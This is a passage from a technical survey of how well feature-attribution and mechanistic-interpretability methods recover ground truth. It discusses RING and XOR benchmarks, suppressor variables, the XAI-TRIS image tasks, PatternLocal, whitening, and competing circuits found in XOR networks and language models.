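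| Model | Oh's method | k-SII |
|---|---|---|
| True function | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Random forest | 0.891 | 0.944 |
| Boosted trees | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Neural network | 0.856 | 0.948 |

Both methods are nearly perfect on the true function, but on the same neural networks Oh's method recovered 0.856 of the pairs and k-SII recovered 0.948. At least part of that gap must come from Oh's method rather than the fitted models, because k-SII found pairs in those models that Oh's method missed. Oh attributes the gap mainly to random sampling error, which can hide weak interactions when a formula contains several. An explanation method can therefore be accurate on the true function and still make mistakes of its own on a trained network.

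Oh also labels how each feature acts in a prediction:

- Inactive: the feature has no noticeable effect.
- Standalone: it has the same effect alone and in context.
- Amplified: the other features strengthen its effect.
- Redundant: the other features already supply the same effect, as when both inputs to OR are on.
- Gated: another feature switches its effect off, as when the other input to AND is off.
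- Reversed: the context turns its effect around.

The labels contain information that interaction scores lack. The Shapley interaction is −0.25 both for OR with both inputs on and for AND with one input off, although the logic is opposite. Oh's rules classify both XOR features as amplified, but that word doesn't fit features that have no effect alone.

On the fitted models, 95% of the labels matched those on the true function. The many inactive features, which are easy to label, probably raise that figure. A measure that weights all six labels equally was 0.85 to 0.86. The labels also depend on how large an effect must be to count. At the ring point directly to the right of the centre, in the middle of the band, vertical position has a standalone effect of −0.046 and an in-context effect of +0.39. It counts as amplified under Oh's default threshold, which would be 0.05 there, but would count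 as reversed with a threshold of 0.04.

In another test, Oh hid five interacting pairs among as many as 200 features. Ranking single features by the average size of their interaction effects put all ten interacting features in the top 12 every time. The models were forests and boosted trees, so we don't yet know whether this ranking works on a neural network that has barely learned the target.

### A protocol for one RING+XOR experiment

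These checks work best together. Suppose a researcher wants to test an attribution method on RING+XOR with 1,000 training points and 16 features, 12 of which are decoys.

1. Run the method on the formula. Instead of the label, use a graded score, the larger of 0.0704 − |*distance from the centre* − 0.35| and (*X*₂ − 0.5)(0.5 − *X*₃) − 0.0337. This is zero or more exactly when the point is positive. If the method, averaged over many points, does not put the four relevant features on top, it has failed without any network being involved.

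2. Train ten networks from different initial weights and measure their accuracy on 10,000 new points. New points cost nothing here, and the 167 or so in one held-out part of the benchmark would leave a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A network clearly above 79.5% uses all four relevant features.

3. Redraw each feature in turn at all 10,000 points, and record how often the network's answer changes and how far its numerical output moves. Then redraw all the decoys together, in case many small effects add up. Decide in advance how large an effect must be for a feature to count as used.

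4. Compare the explanation of each network with both lists, the features in the target and the features that the network uses. If the method under test is a form of ablation, use different replacement values from the ones the method uses.

The formulas for the two parts give the expected redraw results for three idealised networks. The last three columns show how often the answer changes.

| Network | Accuracy | Redraw a ring feature | Redraw an XOR feature | Redraw a decoy |
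|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned everything | 100% | 26% | 26% | 0% |
| Learned only the ring | 79% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| Learned only XOR | 78% | 0% | 37% | 0% |

Real networks will fall somewhere in between. For example, a network with 77% accuracy might change its answer for 36% of points when either ring feature is redrawn, 6% for decoy 7, 3% for *X*₃, 2% for *X*₂ and almost never for the other decoys. If method A ranks the two ring features, decoy 7 and *X*₃ highest, its best-*p* score is 75%. If method B ranks the four relevant features highest, it scores 100%. The redraws support method A, because the network relies on decoy 7 more than on *X*₂. That reliance on decoy 7 is the network's error, and it doesn't show up in method B's ranking.

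Retraining is useful here for finding out why the network failed, not for grading the explanations. The researcher can train the same architecture on only the four relevant features. If accuracy rises to nearly 100%, the decoys were the obstacle. If it stays near 79%, the network can't learn the whole target from 1,000 points even without decoys, and the researcher can next try 100,000 points.

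## What changes when irrelevant features are correlated with relevant ones?

When irrelevant features are correlated with relevant ones, an ideal classifier can benefit from using them, and redrawing a feature's value can produce a point that is not typical of the data. Neither happens in the ring and XOR datasets, because their irrelevant features are independent of everything else.

### A feature that only cancels noise

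Suppose the label *z* is −1 or 1 with equal probability. One instrument records the label with some noise η, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A second instrument records only the noise:

*x*₁ = *z* + η

*x*₂ = η

A classifier that uses only *x*₁ is right 84% of the time, while one that uses only *x*₂ can only guess, because the noise is unrelated to the label. But *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *z*, so a model that subtracts *x*₂ from *x*₁ is always right. Statisticians call *x*₂ a suppressor variable, a feature that is independent of the label but helps prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

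Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a more general version, in which the noise in the two features has correlation *c* and standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂. The weights of the best classifier then satisfy

*w*₂ / *w*₁ = −*c* · *s*₁ / *s*₂

so any correlation at all gives the suppressor a nonzero weight. With *c* = 0.8 and both standard deviations equal to 1, adding *x*₂ raises the accuracy from 84% to 95%.

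*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. The normal level of a disease marker differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose more accurately. A doctor who sees that the patient's sex influenced the model may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

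The redraw check from the previous section counts *x*₂ as a used feature. In the example with *x*₁ − *x*₂, replacing *x*₂ with a random value changes the perfect model's answer for 24% of points. Most of the altered points could never occur, since *x*₁ − *x*₂ is always −1 or 1 in the data. But the answer still changes for about 22% of points when the new value is drawn only from those possible for the given *x*₁. A correctly trained model can therefore depend on a feature that carries no information about the label.

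### Is it a mistake to credit the suppressor?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that it is. They want attribution methods to have the "statistical association property": a feature may get a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the label. A method may leave out an associated feature, but any nonzero score for *x*₂ is a false positive. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and permutation importance all lack this property. With the correlation of 0.8 above, the formulas of Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues imply that shuffling *x*₂ raises the model's squared error a third as much as shuffling *x*₁.

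*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) bases its case on how people use explanations. It describes a model that predicts diabetes from blood glucose and the carbohydrates in the patient's breakfast. Breakfast raises glucose but has no connection with having diabetes. The paper's formula gives a patient with a glucose reading of 130 a 99% chance of diabetes after 20 grams of carbohydrate but only 21% after 60 grams, because the larger breakfast accounts for the high reading. The model's adjustment for breakfast is correct, but its Shapley values show carbohydrates counting against diabetes, which a reader could take to mean that a big breakfast protects people from the disease.

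Many developers of attribution methods start from the opposite requirement, which integrated gradients satisfied on the ring. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get credit. When only *x*₂ differs, the output *x*₁ − *x*₂ differs too, so *x*₂ must get credit. The statistical association property requires that *x*₂ get none, so no method can satisfy both requirements on this model.

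The disagreement is partly about what it means to use a feature. Haufe and colleagues point out that if the noise changed, both instruments would record the change and the model's output would stay the same. They therefore question whether such a model "uses" *x*₂. But if the second instrument breaks, only *x*₂ changes and the predictions go wrong, so an engineer looking for the fault needs an explanation that names *x*₂.

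Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs a list of all the features the model uses, and that most attribution methods aim to provide one. They argue that a regulator can't use the same list to tell whether the model discriminates. A hiring model might put weight on a protected attribute such as sex because the attribute predicts job performance, or because doing so removes the attribute's influence from a biased test score. In the second case, deleting the attribute would bring the bias back.

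So the two camps can agree on every fact about *x*₁ − *x*₂ and still grade the same explanation differently. *Null importance* (2026) separates several meanings of "unimportant". It runs a range of methods on ten artificial datasets with 18 features each, then grades the same scores against each meaning. Crediting the suppressor is correct if the question is whether an explanation is faithful. It is fair to call that credit a false positive when someone reads the score as evidence about the label, which people often do.

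### The single-feature rule and XOR

XOR is an awkward case for the statistical association property because each of its two relevant features, taken alone, is independent of the label. Applied strictly, the property makes crediting either feature a false positive, so the only acceptable explanation of a perfect XOR network is one that credits no features.

The same thing happens with Pattern, a method that Haufe and others designed to ignore suppressors. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. For *x*₁ − *x*₂, the output is *z*, which is independent of *x*₂, so the suppressor scores zero. But the XOR score −*x*₀*x*₁ also has zero covariance with each feature, so both relevant features score zero too. The rule can also conflict with one of the purposes for which Haufe and colleagues call it necessary, discovering diseases caused by complex interactions between genes.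 If two genes acted as a pure XOR, a method that followed the rule could not name them.

One way to handle this is to widen the rule. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), a set of image tasks that includes an XOR, lets a feature also count if it is associated with the label "by construction". The XOR features then count because the designers put them there. Each pixel of the XOR shapes has the same distribution in both classes, so the resulting list doesn't match the older, single-feature definition on the XOR task, although the paper says it does. The wider rule works for artificial data, but it can't determine whether a feature counts in data that nobody constructed.

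Martin and Haufe make a more principled repair. They concede that looking at features singly is not enough, and they replace the statistical rule with one about causes. In XOR, both features are causes of the label. In the suppressor example, the label and the noise are both causes of *x*₁. Ordinary Shapley values measure what a feature adds once the values of other features have been observed. The new method, cc-Shapley, measures what it adds once someone has *set* those other features by intervention:

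*E*[*Y* | *X*ⱼ, do(*S*)] − *E*[*Y* | do(*S*)]

Here *S* is the set of other features and "do" marks the intervention. Setting *x*₁ by hand cuts its connection with the label and the noise, so *x*₂ no longer helps to predict anything and gets zero. Setting one XOR feature by hand leaves the rule intact, so the other becomes fully informative and keeps its credit. (Their own example multiplies two features that are 0 or 1. That is AND, where each feature is informative alone. The argument holds if the values are −1 and 1, which gives XOR.)

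The repair requires knowing the causal structure, which can't be determined from the data alone. The same table of *x*₁, *x*₂ and *z* could have come from a process that generated the two features first and then computed the label as *x*₁ − *x*₂. In that case *x*₂ would be a cause of the label and would deserve credit. Kohavi and John's definition of strong relevance, which uses only probabilities, treats the suppressor and the XOR features alike because each adds information once the other feature is known.

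cc-Shapley also answers a different question from the one that ring and XOR tests ask. It trains fresh models to predict the label from various sets of features, so its scores describe the data. They don't reveal whether a particular network uses a feature.

### Shapes on smooth backgrounds

XAI-TRIS is the largest attempt to measure how much suppressors matter in nonlinear tasks. Each dataset has 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, and each image shows one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris, on a noisy background. In the plain version, the noise in each background pixel is independent. In the correlated version, Clark and colleagues blur the noise so that neighbouring pixels share it. A pixel just outside a shape then indicates how much noise there is inside, so a network can subtract that noise. A third version uses photographs as backgrounds.

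The table describes the four tasks. "Strength" is the weight of the shape relative to the background. Accuracy is for a convolutional network, the standard design for images. Each pair lists the plain background first and the correlated one second.

| Task | What determines the class | Strength | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | T at top left, or L at bottom right | 0.03 / 0.02 | 90.1 / 99.9 |
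| Multiplicative | The same, but the shape multiplies the background | 0.64 / 0.04 | 100.0 / 98.5 |
| Moving | T or L, anywhere and rotated | 0.575 / 0.375 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| XOR | Both shapes present, with equal or opposite signs | 0.1 / 0.1 | 100.0 / 100.0 |

They tested 16 attribution methods on this network, on a fully connected network and, for the linear task, on a linear model. They applied the methods only to images that the models had classified correctly. Their measures included the share of the attribution that fell on the shapes and the earth mover's distance, which reflects how far the attribution would have to move across the image to match the shapes.

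Scores were lower in most cases with correlated backgrounds. No method was best overall. On the moving and XOR tasks with correlated backgrounds, nearly every method did worse than a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that uses no information about the network.

The scores may have dropped for more than one reason. In three of the four tasks, the shapes were also fainter on the correlated backgrounds, because Clark and colleagues adjusted the shapes' strength until the networks were accurate enough. These include the moving task, where the drop was clearest. XOR gives the cleanest comparison, since the strength was 0.1 and the accuracy about 100% on both kinds of background.

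Even there, a lower score doesn't show that the methods misdescribed the network. Clark and colleagues allow for a network that uses only some of the shape's pixels, and their measure of the share of attribution on the shapes doesn't penalise an explanation for leaving out the rest. But they don't allow for a network that uses the background. If the network subtracts noise that the background shares with the shape, a faithful explanation has to put some of its attribution on the background. Altering the background pixels and rerunning the network would have shown how much it relied on them.

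Attribution methods can also highlight the wrong pixels for reasons other than suppression. Haufe and colleagues describe a controlled study in which methods favoured visually prominent parts of an image whether those parts were informative, irrelevant or absent from the training data. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that this bias threatens the interpretation of attributions, as suppressors do.

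### Correcting the explanation

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, add a suppressor to XOR itself. Two independent signals *s*₁ and *s*₂ determine the label, which is positive when they have the same sign, and a disturbance *d* contaminates both measurements:

*x*₁ = *s*₁ + *d*

*x*₂ = *s*₂ − *d*

*x*₃ = *d*

A perfect model computes (*x*₁ − *x*₃)(*x*₂ + *x*₃), which equals *s*₁*s*₂. Its gradients with respect to *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are *s*₂, *s*₁ and *s*₁ − *s*₂. With *s*₁ = 0.8 and *s*₂ = −0.5, the gradients are −0.5, 0.8 and 1.3, so saliency ranks the suppressor, *x*₃, first. This happens whenever the signals have opposite signs, which is half the time.

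PatternLocal starts from a linear explanation of the model near one point, such as LIME's. It then scores each feature by its covariance with that explanation's output over nearby training points. In the example, the suppressor's score becomes 0 and the other two scores stay at −0.5 and 0.8. PatternLocal therefore gives nonzero scores to XOR features, unlike the original Pattern.

The calculation assumes that the features have the same covariance near the point as in the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood the features vary almost independently, and the correction disappears. With 2,500 simulated points, the suppressor's score did come out close to zero. But the model's output depends on *x*₃, so a near-zero score is an error by the standard of faithfulness.

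On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on the XOR task. It also did best on the moving shapes with a plain background, but edge detectors matched or beat it when the background was correlated. In another XOR test, PatternLocal performed about the same as the researchers gradually replaced independent noise with correlated noise, while every other method got worse.

The researchers tuned each method over 200 trials to bring its explanations as close as possible to the correct answers on a separate set of images. Tuning against correct answers is a large advantage that real data would not offer. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, while saliency, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation had none.

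Another test used brain scans with artificial lesions, where the network had to tell regular lesion shapes from irregular ones. The table gives the earth mover's distance and the share of attribution that fell outside the lesions, so lower is better in every column. The last two columns keep only attributions above 0.9 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

| Method | Distance, all | Outside, all | Distance, top only | Outside, top only |
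|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Saliency | 0.124 | 93% | 0.171 | 80% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |

Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks. The scans don't bear this out. PatternLocal had the smallest distance only after the researchers discarded the lower scores, and it put more of its attribution outside the lesions than integrated gradients did either way. (The 54% is an average over very uneven results, and PatternLocal was at a disadvantage because it scored whole patches of the scan, which don't follow the lesions' outlines.)

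### Removing the correlation first

Another remedy is to whiten the data before training. This replaces the features with mixtures of them that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Some versions keep each new feature close to one of the old ones, so a researcher can still display its score at the original pixel.

Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested four whitening transforms and a related technique, partial regression, on 8 × 8 versions of the XAI-TRIS images. They trained new networks on each transformed dataset and applied 16 attribution methods. Averaged over tasks and methods, three of the whitening transforms brought the scores nearly back to their level on plain backgrounds. Partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part of it that the other features can't predict, helped much less.

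The order was reversed in the two-feature suppressor problem. Only partial regression gave the suppressor a weight of zero in the best linear model, and the three transforms that had worked on images failed. The paper explains that the two-feature result does not hold with more features and concludes that whitening does not protect against suppressors in general.

It is also unclear what the better scores mean. In the example with *x*₁ = *z* + η and *x*₂ = η, partial regression turns the two features into *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁/2. The first is the label itself, so a new network needs nothing else, and a faithful explanation gives all the credit to "feature 1". But the subtraction still happens, now during data preparation, so an error in *x*₂ would spoil the prediction exactly as before.

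### Causes and correlates

An irrelevant feature can also be correlated with the label itself, for instance when a common cause influences both. Such a feature helps to predict the label on its own, so it is neither a decoy nor a suppressor. Passemiers and colleagues included many such features in DAG, the fifth artificial dataset of their benchmark. The name stands for "directed acyclic graph", a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop.

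Seven features in DAG cause the label. If we also count features that are only correlated with it, 81 are predictive. The table gives the best-*p* scores under both definitions, with *p* = 7 and *p* = 81.

| Method | 7 causal features | 81 predictive features |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.3 | 9.7 |
| Mutual information | 14.3 | 7.0 |
| LassoNet | 14.3 | 6.8 |
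| mRMR | 16.7 | 6.6 |
| Random forest | 21.4 | 12.8 |
| TreeSHAP | 28.6 | 13.4 |
| Concrete Autoencoder | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| FSNet | 0.0 | 3.9 |

A score of 14.3% means finding one of the seven causal features. Thirteen of the 21 methods got exactly this score, which suggests that only one of the seven was easy to find. TreeSHAP found two on average. Over six training runs, it made six more correct placements out of 42 than saliency maps did.

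The lower scores for the 81 features should be compared with chance. FSNet and the Concrete Autoencoder predicted the label no better than guessing. If they also ranked the features at random, their scores of 4% to 5% are the chance level, which implies that the dataset has roughly 2,000 features. By that estimate, the attribution methods did about twice as well as chance, and TreeSHAP about three times as well.

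A good explanation might not score 100% on the causal list, because a network can also predict the label from correlated features, and a faithful method would then have to name them. The causal list also includes features that affect the label only through other features. *Null importance* includes a dataset built on such chains, where the earlier causes add no information about the label once the later ones are known, so even an ideal classifier could ignore the earlier ones.

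Correlation can make importance scores too low or too high. In a simulation in *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), leaving out one feature at a time and refitting the model correctly identified the important feature when its correlation with another was 0.2. At 0.8, its score shrank because the other feature could partly replace it. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), several methods assigned importance to an artificial feature that had a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the real features but provided no further information about the outcome. Permutation importance gave it a score of zero because the fitted model did not use it.

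## If the inputs are known, is it also known how the network computes XOR?

Two networks can use the same two inputs, give the same answer every time, and still compute XOR differently. Let the inputs A and B each be on (1) or off (0). One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is on but not both:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

Another is to look for each of the two positive cases separately:

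(A and not B) or (B and not A)

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network of Rumelhart and colleagues is close to the first formula, because its hidden unit turns on only when both inputs are on.

The two formulas give the same output for every combination of A and B, so tests that only change those inputs, such as ablation, Shapley values and redraws, give the same results for both. But the formulas can fail on different inputs when a gate breaks. If the "A and B" gate is stuck off, the first formula becomes OR and is wrong only when both inputs are on. If the "A and not B" gate is stuck off, the second formula is wrong only when A is on alone.

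Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's internal algorithm from its weights and activations (the values its units take). Researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that reproduces some behaviour. A complete explanation covers both where the computation happens and what algorithm it follows.

### Enumerating the explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation passes the field's own tests. They trained XOR networks small enough to check every candidate explanation, and searched in two ways.

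The "where-then-what" strategy starts with the circuit. The researchers went through every possible circuit and kept those that reproduced the network's behaviour on their own. For each of these, they looked for ways to interpret the units as logic gates. An activation is a number, so an interpretation must specify which values count as "on". The interpretation passes if the gates give the right on/off values for every input.

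A small made-up network shows how two interpretations can both pass. Its two hidden units compute *L*(A − B) and *L*(B − A), where *L*(*z*) is *z* if *z* is positive and 0.1*z* otherwise. The network outputs "on" if the two units' values add up to more than 0.5.

| A | B | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 0 | 1 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | on |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | on |
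| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |

If a unit counts as on above 0.5, unit 1 computes "A and not B", unit 2 computes "B and not A", and the output is their OR. If a unit counts as on above −0.05, unit 1 is off only when B alone is on, unit 2 is off only when A alone is on, and the output is on when at least one unit is off. Both interpretations fit all four rows, but unit 1 detects A alone in the first and B alone in the second.

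The "what-then-where" strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the network for activations that could represent its intermediate steps. An interchange intervention tests them by running the network on one input, replacing those activations with their values from another input, and checking whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

This test rejects one of the two interpretations of the made-up network, the one with the cut at −0.05. Suppose both inputs are off and unit 1 is given the value it has when only B is on, −0.1. Under that interpretation, unit 1 counts as off, so the answer should turn on. But the sum is only −0.1, and the answer stays off, as the interpretation with the cut at 0.5 predicts. The second interpretation also passes every other swap, but these two units need not be the only place in the network where it would pass. If a second hidden layer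 copied them, swaps in either layer would pass.

In their main XOR example, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, giving about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation. When they started from the algorithm instead, they found 159 mappings onto the network that passed the causal test. A second XOR network had 59 valid circuits and 114,230 interpretations, and 4 of the 56 candidate formulas fitted it.

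A network that gets all four XOR cases right must use both inputs. The ring and XOR tests of attribution methods check which inputs a network uses, so they would add nothing here. We still don't know which circuit computes XOR, which gates it uses or where they are in the network. Many explanations can fit this one network, which is a different problem from the Rashomon effect, where many models fit the same dataset.

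The raw counts probably overstate the disagreement. Calling a unit's high value "off" instead of "on" changes the formula but not the computation, and some circuits may be others with an unnecessary connection added. But such duplicates can't account for all of the disagreement. *How Far Can Observation Take Us?*, part of a series of follow-up experiments on the website LessWrong, repeated the circuit search on an XOR network with two hidden layers of two units each. This network has ten connections, so there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to keep or cut them. Several circuits were perfect, and many of these were not contained in one another.

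### Larger networks and other tasks

The problem persisted when Méloux and colleagues used larger networks, trained them for longer, added noise or trained one network on several logic functions at once. The number of valid explanations grew steeply with the size of the network. They also found competing circuits in a network trained on images of handwritten digits.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* looked for conditions that make circuits closer to unique, again using small networks and logic functions. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Methods that push weights towards zero were only weakly associated with uniqueness, although they might be expected to leave a single circuit. Task complexity mattered a great deal. The simpler the task, the more redundant circuits there were for a single causal pathway.

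That result makes XOR less representative than it first seems. With two on/off inputs, a circuit has to match the network in only four cases. A task with thousands of distinct inputs rules out more candidate circuits, but a larger network also contains more of them.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues compare the problem to identifiability in statistics. A model's parameters are identifiable if only one set of values would fit perfect data. By that standard, the explanations of their networks are not identifiable. A researcher who finds one good circuit in a large model can't assume it is the only one.

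They say several such explanations may be acceptable for predicting or controlling what the network does, but not for understanding how it works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper by some of the same researchers, takes the pragmatic side, treating an explanation as a simplified model that should answer a stated set of questions about the network, including what happens under interventions. It also recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights, to check whether the method also "finds" an explanation there.

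The pragmatic answer works only if the competing explanations give the same answers to the questions that matter. The two XOR formulas give the same output for every input but different outputs when a gate breaks, so an engineer who wants to repair or edit the network needs to know which one is right. Circuits can also behave differently on new inputs. In *How Far Can Observation Take Us?*, circuits that matched on the four standard inputs behaved very differently on other inputs if the network had been trained without noise.

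### Would stricter tests pick a winner?

The other reply is that the tests are too easy. The LessWrong series tried several harder ones on its four-unit XOR network. Preferring the circuit with the fewest connections didn't identify a single circuit, because different circuits tied. Testing with noisy inputs and inputs far outside the usual range still left two leading candidates, circuits 34 and 44.

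*Poking and Editing the Circuits* then changed activations inside the network and compared the effects with those in each circuit. Circuit 34 matched the full network slightly better. But setting units outside either circuit to extreme values also changed the network's output, which neither circuit explains.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* got a clearer result by mixing activations from two inputs, taking the circuit's from one and the rest of the network's from the other. Several circuits perfectly preserved the original answer when the rest of the network's activations changed. Circuit 34 stood out only when the test measured how much the rest of the network could do without it. This criterion is biased towards large circuits, since the whole network leaves nothing outside and passes automatically. It also identified only a set of units, because the variants of circuit 34 with different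 connections between those units all scored the same.

How strict a causal test is depends on which functions it allows for translating activations into the steps of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any function is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. They got perfect scores on interchange interventions even for language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, because a sufficiently flexible translation can do the computation itself.

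Allowing only linear translations avoids this, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues found that the translation needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed. The translation's simplicity may therefore be better evidence than the score, but they know of no principled way to weigh the two against each other.

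### The same question in language models

Studies in 2026 found competing circuits in language models too, though their interpretations differ. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a standard task in which a model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. They searched GPT-2 for one circuit, then for a second, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96. Each was 100% accurate with all connections outside it set to zero.

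This shows that either circuit *can* do the task, but not that the intact model uses both. Choosing which of some 32,500 connections to keep is a kind of training, and it may produce a solution that the full model doesn't rely on. Removing the first circuit and keeping everything else cut accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing, although 1,193 of the second circuit's connections were still in place. The second circuit therefore doesn't work as an independent backup, because either the 96 connections it shares with the first are crucial or the rest of the model interferes with it.

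In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that different circuits can perform the same computation. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a task that requires copying a word from earlier in a sequence, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The search for circuits removes connections one by one, so when two are interchangeable, a small difference in the data can decide which one stays.

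To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished the two rules. Their result weakens the case for treating circuits as rival explanations, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement over algorithms in the XOR networks, where more than one formula passed the causal test.

Redundancy may also vary from one answer to the next. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three small language models on two-step questions, such as one with the intermediate step "Simba" and the answer "Scar", and selected 12 units per model for each question. Replacing the units' activations with those from the first step often switched the model's preference to the intermediate answer. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 units. In 17 of the 28 cases where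 the full group switched the preference, two subsets with no units in common could each do so alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only weakly preferred the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where its preference was strong. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that circuits and algorithms don't match one to one, and ask the easier question of whether two networks follow the same algorithm, whatever it is. They hand-coded six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 network variants of each algorithm and compared the networks' internal activations. On a scale where 1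 means two sets of variants are indistinguishable by this comparison, different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the counting algorithms.

The same approach might distinguish a network that computes "(A or B) and not (A and B)" from one that detects the two positive cases separately. But the comparison needs variants of each network that are known to preserve its algorithm. Sun and Toneva make variants of a trained network by altering the parts outside its circuit, so they first have to decide which circuit is the right one.

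## How far do results on toy targets carry over to real data?

Passemiers and colleagues conclude that explanations of neural networks are "still far from being reliable" when a table hides a few nonlinear features among many noisy ones. They go on to apply this to practice, where they expect neural feature selection methods to have "a very low probability of discovering relevant features", especially if the data points don't outnumber the features. The step from artificial tables to real ones relies on two premises:

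1. The toy task is simpler than real tasks.
2. A method that fails on a simpler task will also fail on harder ones.

If both are true, failing on a ring or an XOR discredits a method everywhere.

### Is the toy task simpler?

Each rule is simple enough to fit on one line, but finding the two relevant features among 2,048 with 1,000 data points may be harder than many real problems, because no other feature can substitute for them.

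Real tables often contain a lot of overlapping information. Neekhra, Gupta and Chakrabarti (2025), in *On the (In)Significance of Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Datasets*, trained random forests on small random subsets of the columns in 30 datasets, most of which record gene activity. In 28 of them, at least one subset predicted about as well as the full table, usually with an area under the ROC curve within 5% of the full table's. For example, 50 random genes out of 20,253 distinguished two kinds of lung cancer as well as the full set did. By contrast, in the widest RING table, a random 1% of the columns would contain both relevant features about once in 11,000 draws.

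Neekhra and colleagues overstate how redundant features are when they say that any arbitrary set is as good as any other. In their comparison on a leukaemia dataset, 51 genes from a published selection gave an accuracy of 98.6%, against 86% for 51 random genes. There is still some redundancy, which makes the outcome easier to predict but an explanation harder to grade, because no single list of genes is correct. The toy task is therefore harder to learn than many real tasks, although explanations of it are much easier to grade.

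Real tables can be very wide, since sequencing a genome can produce millions of measurements per person. But it is unusual for a table this wide to have only two useful columns and no others that can substitute for them. Passemiers and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets "might be too peculiar compared to reality".

In the benchmark, forests found the ring features easily and struggled with XOR, while networks did the opposite. This contradicts the second premise, which requires tasks to have the same order of difficulty for every method. A method that fails on one target may also fail on real tasks that pose the same difficulty, such as finding a strong interaction hidden among hundreds of irrelevant columns, but the failure is weak evidence about tasks that are difficult for other reasons.

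### What a pass is worth

Passing a toy test is weaker evidence than failing it if the test is easy, but not necessarily if it is hard. Suppose that 95% of the methods that work well on real data pass an easy test, but so do 80% of the methods that don't. A pass is then only 1.2 times as likely from a good method as from a bad one (0.95/0.80), while a failure is four times as likely from a bad one (0.20/0.05). The XOR test in *xDNN(ASP)* was probably easy, with 1,000 points and only eight decoys. SHAP and the new system ranked the same features highest, so the test doesn't show that either is better.

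When good methods usually fail too, a pass is stronger evidence than a failure. If 10% of good methods and 1% of bad ones pass, a pass is ten times as likely from a good method, but a failure is only 1.1 times as likely from a bad one (0.99/0.90). For methods that explain a network, the widest ring tables are closer to this case, because the network has learned almost nothing.

Passing a test is also weak evidence if the method would have given the same answer whatever the network had learned. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes a test in which the language model Claude Opus 5.5 read the raw weights of small image classifiers and had to work out what they had learned. It named CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs, for networks trained on CIFAR-10. It gave the same answer for networks trained on pictures of fast food, so a test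 on the CIFAR-10 networks alone would have looked like a success.

### Eleven more datasets

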